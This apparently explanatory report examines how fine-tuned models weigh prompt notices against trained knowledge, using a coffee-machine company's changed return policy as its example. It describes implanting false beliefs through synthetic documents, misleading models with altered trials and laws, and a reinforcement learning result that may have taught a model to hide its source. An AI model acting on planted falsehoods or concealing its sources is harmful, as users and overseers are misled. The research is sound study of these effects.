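A stricter probe, trained partly on other implanted facts, identified most of the false facts implanted in a smaller Llama model. It missed all the facts dated after the training cutoff and three of the five dated before it. The probe may have relied partly on quirks of the synthetic documents, which used words expressing surprise unusually often, so detection does not prove that the model treated the claim as false.

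These results suggest that heavy fine-tuning against strong earlier knowledge can change a model's usual answer but leave the change easy to reverse. The company's "30 days" rule differs because the chat model had probably never encountered the company's return policy, so training on the handbook had little or no earlier knowledge to override. How firmly the model holds the rule then depends more on how the company trained it.

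### How many documents, and how varied?

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per fact. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Models trained on 10,000 documents gave the false answer to most direct questions about the subtle facts and those dated before the cutoff. Belief in the egregious facts kept rising with more documents.

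In a harder test, the prompt contained both the full true account and the full false one, and the model had to choose between them. As the number of training documents grew, models kept becoming more likely to choose the false account, which they had been trained on. This is the closest the study comes to measuring how the number of training documents affects a model's response to a passage that contradicts its training. But the prompt also contained the false account, so the test doesn't show what models would do if they saw only the true one.

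With the number of training steps fixed, a model can go through 40,000 documents once or 2,000 documents 20 times. Repeating a substantially smaller set of documents did not weaken belief in the more plausible facts. But for one egregious claim, that programmers widely use "ignore below" comments to make reviewers skip code, the share of direct questions answered with the false claim fell from 80% to 50%.

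The variety of the documents had a different effect. The researchers held the number of documents at 40,000 and reduced the number of different prompts used to generate them, until every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Answers to direct questions barely changed, but models trained on varied documents were much better at applying the fact in indirect reasoning. This agrees with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that models trained on repeated statements could recite a fact but often failed to use it.

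Documents that stated the claim clearly and agreed with one another also strengthened the model's belief. How realistic the documents were mattered much less, and replacing invented people and institutions with well-known ones made no difference. A model would therefore not necessarily hold information more firmly if it came from an official handbook than if it came from an unofficial source.

Three epochs of the company's handbook would show the model the return period only 30 times, compared with at least 500 in these experiments. That may still be enough, since the model had no earlier answer to unlearn.

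### Epochs, rank and recall

Studies show how quickly a model can learn facts that don't contradict what it has already learned. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions about invented people, such as which subject each had studied. The model correctly answered about 50% of the training questions about people new to it after three epochs, and over 95% after 20. The test repeated the training questions, which makes recall easier than it would be for a fact in a handbook.

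Fine-tuning on new facts also made the model worse at recalling older ones. When every training example about one attribute, such as university, concerned a new person, accuracy on that attribute fell for people the model had already learned about. The average loss was 52% after one epoch, 53% after five and 49% after 20, relative to models trained only on familiar facts. Most of the loss therefore happened in the first epoch, while recall of the new facts kept improving after it.

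Dang and colleagues link the damage to attention. After learning new facts, the model attended less to the person's name in the question and relied more on the words around it. Ending the training with familiar facts, equal to 20% of the data, restored much of that attention and most of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning can evidently make a model worse at recalling facts that the fine-tuning data never mentioned.

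The rank of a LoRA adapter also limits how much a model can memorise. In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained models to reproduce the numbers in a phone book exactly.

| Phone numbers recalled exactly | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 18.7% | 37.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 37.5% | 84.8% | 100% |

Before memorisation was complete, the reduction in training error closely followed a power law,

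reduction in error = C × r^α × ℓ^(−β) + b,

where r is the rank and ℓ is the length of the text to memorise. The other letters are constants fitted to the model and data, and C, α and β are positive. A higher rank therefore brings a larger reduction, and a longer text a smaller one.

Memorizing a phone book takes a lot of capacity because no number helps to predict another. A single fact takes much less. Slocum and colleagues found that after one epoch, a rank-1 adapter had learned their false facts much less well than a rank-64 adapter, but after ten epochs it had implanted strong beliefs. Extra epochs can therefore make up for a low rank, at least for a single claim with its supporting details, so a low rank doesn't guarantee that the model holds a fact only weakly.

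A model can also recall a fact almost perfectly and still usually fail to use it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained six models on biomedical and academic facts. For example, the models learned that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and then had to name the drug that targets a gene expressed in embryos. They recalled 97% or more of the separate facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of these two-step questions.

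The information was often present inside the network. When the researchers copied a model's representation of the starting term from one layer to another, accuracy on two-step questions rose to between 18% and 54%. They chose the layers that gave the best results, so these figures show how much could be recovered rather than how well an ordinary model would do. Models memorised facts faster when all their weights were trained than when LoRA was used, but they were not consistently better at using those facts.

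### Why recall is not resistance

A recall test only checks whether the stored answer is more likely than the alternatives when the prompt contains no evidence. Xu and colleagues point out that if the software always picks the most likely token, a probability above 50% for the correct token guarantees that it is picked. Training can therefore reach 100% recall while leaving some correct answers only slightly more likely than the alternatives and others much more likely.

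The earlier score arithmetic shows why this matters. In an example with invented numbers, the model chooses between only two answers. "30 days" leads "14 days" by some amount when the prompt contains no passage, and a notice of the new rule raises the score of "14 days" by 4.

| Lead of "30 days" without a passage | Chance of "30 days" without a passage | Chance of "30 days" with the notice |
|---|---|---|
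| 0.1 | 52% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

All three models pass the recall test, but only the last one would usually ignore the notice. Training past 100% recall can keep widening the lead, but more and more slowly, because the update from each example is proportional to the remaining error, 1 − p. In this simple picture, with a constant learning rate, once the answer is nearly certain, each further point of lead takes about 2.7 times as much total training.

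Real fine-tuning may also change how readily the model uses passages in general, so two models with the same lead on a recall test could respond differently to the same notice.

The experiments on epochs and rank measured recall, and those on the number of documents measured direct answers and choices between two accounts. None directly measured how the amount of training affects a model's response to a single passage that contradicts the fact. Researchers could test this by giving models different amounts of training on the same fact, then showing each model the same passage. Some models would need training beyond the point of perfect recall, where an ordinary accuracy test can no longer distinguish them.

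### Training a model to treat its prompt as knowledge

Fine-tuning on false documents can also make a model follow its prompt over its training. Ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to replace these runs with one model that would accept any fact placed inside a special tag in its system prompt.

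Each training example has a false fact in the tag, followed by a document that takes the fact to be true. The model has to predict only the document. Because the tag always contains the relevant claim, using it reduces the training error whatever the subject. The researchers also included true facts and ordinary requests with an empty or irrelevant tag, so that the model would not bring up tagged facts everywhere.

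In tests of Qwen3-8B on facts it had never seen in training, the rate of belief on simple questions rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The rise was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of facts.

The increase may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. The paper's strict measure excludes answers that cite the prompt, such as "the provided facts state that". On that measure, the figures in an appendix are about 0.54 for 100 facts and 0.76 for 4,000, so the higher figures appear to include some answers that cited the prompt. The 0.09 for the original model looks like a strict figure, because in another test that model acted on the tagged fact in 30% of responses, but only 8% of responses did so without citing the prompt. Even so, a rise from about 0.09 to 0.76 is large.

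The number of different facts seems to matter more than the number of documents. Models trained on 40 facts reached a strict rate of 0.21 with one document per fact and 0.32 with 500 per fact, or 20,000 documents in total. The run with 100 facts reached about 0.54 with half that many documents. This comparison is rough because the two tests differed in other ways, including the facts used for evaluation. But the result would fit the idea that a model can easily memorise a few facts, whereas with thousands it is more efficient to learn to use the tag.

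The beliefs were less firm than those of 25 comparison models, which Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned separately on 10,000 documents each, with one false fact per model. On questions that required indirect reasoning, the model with the tag came close to these models for most kinds of fact. It did worse than they did when a question assumed the true fact, and when a user insisted twice that reliable sources contradicted its answer. It still resisted better than the original model did when given the same fact in its prompt.

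The weakness again did not show in the model's internal activity. The researchers translated activity in the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were prominent when the original model processed a false fact in the tag. In the trained model, they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones, even though that model gave way under pressure more often than the models trained on a single fact.

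The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the tagged fact without mentioning the tag. The model's belief held up better when users pushed back, but still not as well as with separate fine-tuning. The reward matched their main measure of belief, so the model may partly have learned to stop naming its source.

Model size may also affect this. After training on 1,000 facts, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on tagged facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses did so without crediting the prompt. This counts as failure for researchers who want to implant a belief, but it would be acceptable for the coffee-machine company, since a customer who hears "14 days" doesn't mind if the model adds that the figure came from its instructions.

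The learning rate determined whether the model learned only to use the tag or also stored the false facts. At all three rates tested, belief in tagged facts reached the same level within 64 steps. When the tag was missing, the model did not assert the false facts at the lowest rate, but it began to do so at two and four times that rate.

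## Can a specialised model be corrected by prompting alone?

The coffee-machine company is relying on a notice in the prompt to replace "30 days" with "14 days". Whether a notice is enough depends on what it has to correct. It may only have to supply a fact, such as the new return period. It may also have to specify which source the model should use when the notice and the handbook training conflict. The hardest case is when it has to reverse a habit, for example if fine-tuning has made the model give less weight to notices on any subject.

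A prompt can usually supply a fact if the model hasn't already learned a conflicting one. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave passages to three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models nearly always adopted the information when it didn't conflict with what they had learned. When a passage did conflict, for example by saying that the BBC develops macOS, the models changed their answer in only 42% to 54% of cases. The company could therefore probably use the prompt to add a newly launched machine without much trouble, even if the return period proves harder to change.

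New information can still conflict with what a model has learned about which products exist. One of the models, Mistral, rejected a passage about Windows 13 on the grounds that no such product existed. A model that has learned the company's full product list might likewise deny that a new machine exists.

### How well do plain instructions work?

Ho and colleagues tried ten instructions on the passages that the models had not already followed. The instructions ranged from "Answer the question based on the context" to a request to treat the passage as fiction. The table shows the share of these passages that each model then followed with the best and the worst instruction.

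| Resisted passages followed | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented passages, worst instruction | 55.2% | 40.2% | 66.1% |
| Invented passages, best instruction | 96.0% | 68.9% | 99.4% |
| Altered web passages, worst instruction | 16.4% | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Altered web passages, best instruction | 73.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% |

The best figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best instruction after seeing the results. No wording worked best in every case. "Answer the question based on the context" ranked fifth of ten for Llama and last for Gemma. A company that copies an instruction from someone else's system therefore can't assume it will work as well in its own.

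The web passages were harder partly because the researchers changed only the first mention of the answer, so the true answer sometimes still appeared further down. The best instruction succeeded 61% of the time for Llama, 28% for Mistral and 37% for Gemma when the true answer remained, compared with 85%, 48% and 77% when it did not. The coffee-machine company should therefore check that its search tool no longer fetches old handbook pages, since a page that says "30 days" would contradict the notice in the prompt.

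The instructions for the invented passages also asked for a one-word answer. Without that request, Gemma's best result fell from 99.4% to 80.6%, because the model sometimes gave the passage's answer and then added that the answer was wrong. Customers rarely want one-word replies, so the lower figure is more relevant to the company.

Instructions worked less well when the model had to use the new fact rather than repeat it. Ho and colleagues asked, for example, which country the developer of macOS is based in. A model that accepts the passage should answer "the United Kingdom". Even with the best instruction, Llama answered only 55% of these questions correctly, Mistral 46% and Gemma 44%.

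Some of the corrections also wore off. The researchers took cases where a model had followed the passage and asked the same question again, without challenging the model or giving it new evidence. Llama gave the passage's answer again 81% of the time, Mistral 78% and Gemma 52%. The third time, the figures were 97%, 73% and 68%.

Text that a computer had optimised for the purpose did better than the best plain instruction in most of the tests.

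These results may exaggerate how hard it is to update a model with true information. Every contradicting passage was false, and developers train chat models to reject false claims. The models are also small and old. Jeripity Venkata's larger models always followed the document when told to, although that study did not select cases the models had resisted.

### When an instruction makes the model worse

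Zahraei and colleagues found that models often changed a document's claim when it conflicted with the model's own position, as the discussion of preference training explained. They tested whether they could correct this by starting every prompt with an instruction to report the document faithfully. Across fifteen models, the instruction raised the overall share of faithful summaries by a median of 8.8 percentage points. The gains were largest where unfaithful summaries had been most common, at 17.5 points for GPT-4o and 17.2 for Llama-3.1-70B.

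But only five of the fifteen models exceeded 93% afterwards, and five became less faithful. Gemma-3 12B's faithfulness fell by 6.6 points overall and by 26.3 points on safety topics. Before the instruction, it had often reported a claim accurately and then added a separate note disagreeing with it, which the researchers count as faithful. The instruction ruled out such notes by forbidding any added "knowledge, opinion, or judgment". The model then often produced an unfaithful summary, rather than an accurate one without the note.

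An instruction that allowed a separate note might have avoided this, though Zahraei and colleagues did not try one. The coffee-machine company could compare "never mention the 30-day rule" with "give the current rule, and explain if needed that it replaced a 30-day rule". The second wording lets the model mention the old rule it learned without giving the customer the wrong deadline.

Two other obvious requests failed in some models. Asking Llama-3.1-70B to reason before it summarised claims it disagreed with lowered the share of faithful summaries from 69.6% to 54.3%. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to copy out a document's conclusion almost word for word, rather than summarise it, widened the gap between claims it agreed with and claims it didn't from 32.3 to 45.4 points.

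A prompt is therefore least dependable when it has to reverse behaviour the model learned in training. Goyal and colleagues also found that Llama2-7B's reliance on context fell during instruction tuning even when the prompt told it to use only the context. Neither study tested a model specialised on a company's documents, so the size of the effect in such models is unknown.

### Models that accept bad evidence

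An instruction to trust documents also applies to documents that are wrong. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) show how far this can go in medicine in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. They built their test set, MedCounterFact, from 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, and from reports of real clinical trials. They replaced the treatment throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. In one altered report, a hammer relieved children's ear pain better than a placebo.

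Researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on real trials and on altered versions in which something else replaced the treatment. The models could answer "uncertain", but they mostly drew the conclusion that the original trial supported, whatever the replacement was. Telling them to act as an experienced clinician made no difference. Even when the prompt told them to question the evidence's plausibility, no model's average rate of "uncertain" was more than 13 percentage points higher for the altered trials than for the real ones. Adding warnings from another model that had checked the evidence helped only slightly in the two models where the researchers tried it.

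A model can reasonably follow the trial when the treatment is an invented word, since a new drug would also have an unfamiliar name. But it is worrying that the models responded in much the same way when the treatment was mustard gas or bowling balls.

Models follow a prompt that presents a hammer as a painkiller but not one that says the BBC develops macOS, probably because they have a stored answer about macOS and none about how hammers compare with placebos. Common sense makes the hammer trial implausible but doesn't supply a competing answer with a high score. Repetition may also matter. Mo and colleagues used a probe to track Qwen2.5-7B's internal representation of "toaster" as it read an altered trial. After about six mentions, the probe consistently classified the toaster as a medical treatment. Random medical sentences containing the word didn't have this effect.

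For the coffee-machine company, this suggests that a false notice is most dangerous when it concerns something the handbook doesn't cover. If a customer pastes in "returns are now open for a year", the notice contradicts a rule the model has learned. But if the handbook never mentions shipping, the model may readily accept a notice that "the company pays for return shipping".

Models show a similar dependence on the supplied text when answering legal questions. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, such as whether one act repeals another. They tested seven models without documents, with the relevant laws, and with versions of those laws altered to suggest a wrong answer. They did the same with medical exam questions. The prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading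 text.

| Range of accuracy across seven models | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | 43.7–70.5% | 68.0–97.5% | 13.4–31.8% |
| Medical exam questions | 62.6–86.9% | 63.7–89.7% | 11.0–54.8% |

Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so most of the models were following the altered laws rather than just getting confused. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are more easily misled in law than in medicine, but in their results four of the seven models scored lower with altered medical text than with altered laws. Much of the difference between the two fields comes from two GPT-OSS models, which scored over 50% with altered medical text and under 14% with altered laws.

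Law and medicine differed more clearly in how much correct documents helped. They raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 27 points on law and by about 3 on medicine, where it already knew most of the answers. A company's return policy is more like law here, because a model can't work it out from general knowledge and the company can change it overnight. Believing an altered law isn't obviously a mistake either, since a careful reader given only a text with the wrong date would probably accept the date too.

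### Are specialised models harder to correct than their parents?

Nearly all the models in these two studies are general ones. Mo and colleagues included HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it was no more sensitive to absurd treatments than general models were. In two published examples, Qwen wrote "hammer (ibuprofen)", apparently having worked out the original drug, while HuatuoGPT took the hammer literally. Both still concluded that the hammer worked. HuatuoGPT was also trained to reason at length, so the medical content of its training may not explain the difference.

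*HealthContradict* (2025) reports contrary evidence. When given only an incorrect passage on a health question, the medical model Meditron3-8B answered correctly 60.8% of the time, 23 percentage points more than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The medical models also made better use of correct passages than their general counterparts, so Meditron3-8B's resistance to incorrect passages was probably not just a general tendency to ignore passages. Another medical model, without instruction tuning, was more easily misled than Meditron3-8B. Instruction tuning may therefore explain some of the resistance, although the two medical models also had different base models.

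How specialised training presents documents may matter more than the field. Training with relevant documents made Uzunoglu and colleagues' Qwen3 models more likely to follow documents in the prompt, even incorrect ones. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiments, reports this pattern in health, law, economics and psychology.

None of these comparisons tests a correct update to something the model learned in fine-tuning. A medical model that resists a false passage might also resist a correct new guideline, or it might distinguish the two and follow the guideline. Testing this would require training a model on last year's guidelines, then giving both that model and its parent this year's changes.

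### Changing how the answer is generated

If a prompt isn't enough, a developer can intervene while the model is generating its answer, without retraining it. One such method is context-aware decoding. The model runs twice for each token, once with the passage and once without, and the software combines the scores:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the passage − α × score without it.

The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. The passage changes the gap between the context answer and the stored answer, z_c − z_a, and the method adds a further α times that change.

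In the earlier example with invented numbers, a notice cut the lead of a firmly stored "30 days" over "14 days" from 6 to 2. This is a shift of 4, so the adjusted gap is −2 + 4α. With α = 0.5, the two answers are equally likely. With α = 1, the model picks "14 days" over "30 days" 88% of the time. If the notice had not moved the gap at all, no value of α would help. The method would also amplify the effect of a draft that says "140 days".

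CK-PLUG, the method in *Parameters vs. Context*, is meant to act only where the passage conflicts with the model's memory. It compares how uncertain the model is about the next token with and without the passage. If the passage makes the model less certain, CK-PLUG treats this as a sign of conflict and adjusts the token probabilities. A single setting moves the answer towards the passage or towards memory. In Llama 3 8B, a measure of how often answers came from memory was 42.1% without the method, and the setting could move it from 9.9% to 71.9%. A very persuasive false passage might leave the model certain of the wrong answer, and the method would then not detect a conflict.

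JUICE, short for "Just Run Twice", adjusts attention heads instead of token probabilities. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that two of the four strongest "context heads" in one model favoured memory when a longer passage replaced a single false sentence. Disabling more heads could also work less well than disabling a few, because changing one head alters the information that later heads receive. JUICE therefore uses a handful of examples to find heads with the desired effect across different kinds of conflict. It runs the model once to record these heads' normal outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of those outputs.

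The table compares JUICE, an instruction and context-aware decoding on passages containing a swapped name, the test closest to the company's problem. It also gives the average over five tests.

| Answers that matched the context | No method | Instruction | Context-aware decoding | JUICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, swapped names | 38.7% | 40.9% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, swapped names | 24.5% | 39.6% | 29.8% | 49.5% |
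| Llama 3 8B, swapped names | 18.5% | 33.4% | 34.7% | 35.3% |
| Gemma 2B, average of five tests | 45.0% | 47.4% | 51.1% | 66.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, average of five tests | 34.9% | 39.5% | 41.4% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, average of five tests | 43.4% | 46.9% | 51.2% | 66.8% |

JUICE had the best averages by a wide margin, but for Llama 3 it barely beat a plain instruction on swapped names. Much of its average gain came from a test of finishing proverbs with an unexpected word, where it raised Llama 3's score from 24.5% to 75.4%. These were all base models, and an instruction would probably work better in a chat model.

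Ho and colleagues' tests on chat models support this. On the invented passages that the models had resisted, context-aware decoding succeeded in only 5% to 19% of cases, far less often than even the worst instruction. Given a false passage, a chat model often starts by saying there has been a mistake. The passage makes those words more likely too, so the method may amplify the objection along with the answer.

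They also tested a steering method by Minder and colleagues, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activity. Combined with its own prompt, the method worked on 96% to 98% of the invented passages. In Llama and Gemma, most of this effect came from the prompt, but in Mistral, steering raised the rate from 52% to 96%. The method worked on only 47% to 52% of the web passages, perhaps because the researchers had taken the direction from the invented ones. Zahraei and colleagues found that steering Gemma-3 27B in a similar way raised the share of faithful summaries from 76% to 93%.

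A method that makes a model follow relevant passages can also make it follow irrelevant ones. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods on up to 11 models, using helpful, contradictory and irrelevant passages. It did not test context-aware decoding, CK-PLUG or JUICE, but it did test two related decoding methods and one that disables attention heads. No method was best overall. Disabling memory heads helped with contradictory passages and hurt with irrelevant ones, while one of the decoding methods did the reverse. On realistic questions and fact-checking tasks, the average gain across all kinds of passage was close to zero.

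The methods did much better on simple tests. Prompting, fine-tuning and disabling memory heads all brought every model to a perfect score on single-sentence false facts, but not with Wikipedia passages or web evidence. Prompting had smaller effects than some of the alternatives but rarely did much harm, which is a reason to try it before more elaborate methods.

What the company can try also depends on how much of the model it controls.

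| Method | What the company needs access to | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice or instruction | The prompt | A slightly longer prompt |
| Context-aware decoding | The scores of all candidate tokens at every step | A second run without the passage |
| CK-PLUG | The probabilities of all candidate tokens at every step | A second run without the passage |
| JUICE | The outputs of individual attention heads | A second run with the passage |
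| Steering | The model's internal activity | Very little, once someone has found the direction |
| Retraining | The weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | None |

All of these are possible if the company runs an open model on its own computers. If it fine-tuned a model through a provider that returns only text, it can change the prompt or pay for more training.

### A test for the coffee-machine company

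The published results come from other models and other facts, so the company should test its own system before relying on the notice. It should give the same prompts to the specialised model and to its parent, the chat model the company had before the handbook training, with the notice placed where it will appear in real use.

| Part of the test | Example | What a good result looks like |
|---|---|---|
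| Old rule | "How long do I have to return my machine?", with no notice | "30 days" from the specialised model confirms that it learned the old rule |
| New rule | The same question, with the notice | "14 days" |
| Paraphrases | "I've got 30 days to send it back, haven't I?" | The model corrects the customer |
| Indirect use | "I bought it on 1 March. Can I return it on 20 March?" | No, because 19 days have passed |
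| Indirect control | "I bought it on 1 March. Can I return it on 10 March?" | Yes, under either rule |
| Long conversation | The first question again, after 20 messages about descaling | "14 days" |
| Unrelated questions | "How often should I descale it?" | The same advice as without the notice |

The control question about 10 March shows whether the model has merely become more likely to refuse returns. The unrelated questions should include one about another shop's return policy, in case the model starts to say "14 days" about every shop. The company should also repeat the direct question with an unusual period in the notice, such as 17 days. A model could guess 14 or 30 days because both are common return periods, but it is unlikely to guess 17.

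The indirect questions should have many examples, because most customers will probably describe their own situation instead of asking for the text of the rule. A model could recite "14 days" correctly and still approve a return on day 19, since conflict in Sun and colleagues' tests did far more harm to tasks that required more than copying.

In some of the long test conversations, the model should already have made a mistake. The company can insert an earlier reply that says "30 days" and check whether the model still follows the notice, since models in Jeripity Venkata's tests switched less often after committing to an answer. In other conversations, the customer should insist on the old rule or paste in a false one. The prompt should say that only the company's own notice can change the return period, and these conversations test whether the model follows that instruction.

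Testing the parent model shows whether a failure comes from the specialised training. If the parent also gets the date questions wrong, training on the handbook did not cause the errors. The company can also give both models passages that contradict well-known facts outside the handbook, such as a passage that names the wrong capital for a country, and ask what the passage says. This helps distinguish a firmly stored rule from a general habit, because the specialised model should follow these passages less often than its parent only if its general habit has changed.

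### When to rely on the prompt and when to retrain

The company can rely on the notice if the specialised model does about as well as its parent on every part of the test and the remaining errors are rare enough to tolerate. A small test can't show that errors are rare. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n, so a model with a perfect result in 300 conversations could still have an error rate as high as 1%. That rate may be acceptable for answers about a return period, where the company can honour the mistake, but not for answers about the dose of a drug.

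Some failures are better fixed by changing the system around the model than by retraining it. If both models fail on the dates, ordinary software can calculate the deadline and put the result in the prompt. If the specialised model answers correctly at first but reverts later in the conversation, the company can repeat the notice with every customer message. It should then run the test again with new questions, because a prompt adjusted until it passes one set may fail on another.

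Retraining makes sense if the specialised model keeps failing where its parent succeeds and several reasonable wordings of the notice have not helped. The case is stronger if the failures involve indirect questions, because a firmer instruction may only make the model better at reciting the rule. It is strongest if the model also ignores passages on subjects the handbook never covered. Adding a notice for each rule can't fix that, and the same problem would recur with the next policy change.

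Prompting also becomes harder to rely on as the number of changes grows. One notice about returns is easy to maintain. If the company has revised 40 rules, the prompt becomes a second handbook that contradicts the one the model was trained on, and every answer depends on the model using the right one.

When the company does retrain, it should probably start from the parent model, which never learned the 30-day rule, and remove the old pages from the training data instead of just labelling them "superseded". If the return period is likely to change again, it would be better to leave the number out of the training documents and use the examples with varying periods suggested earlier.
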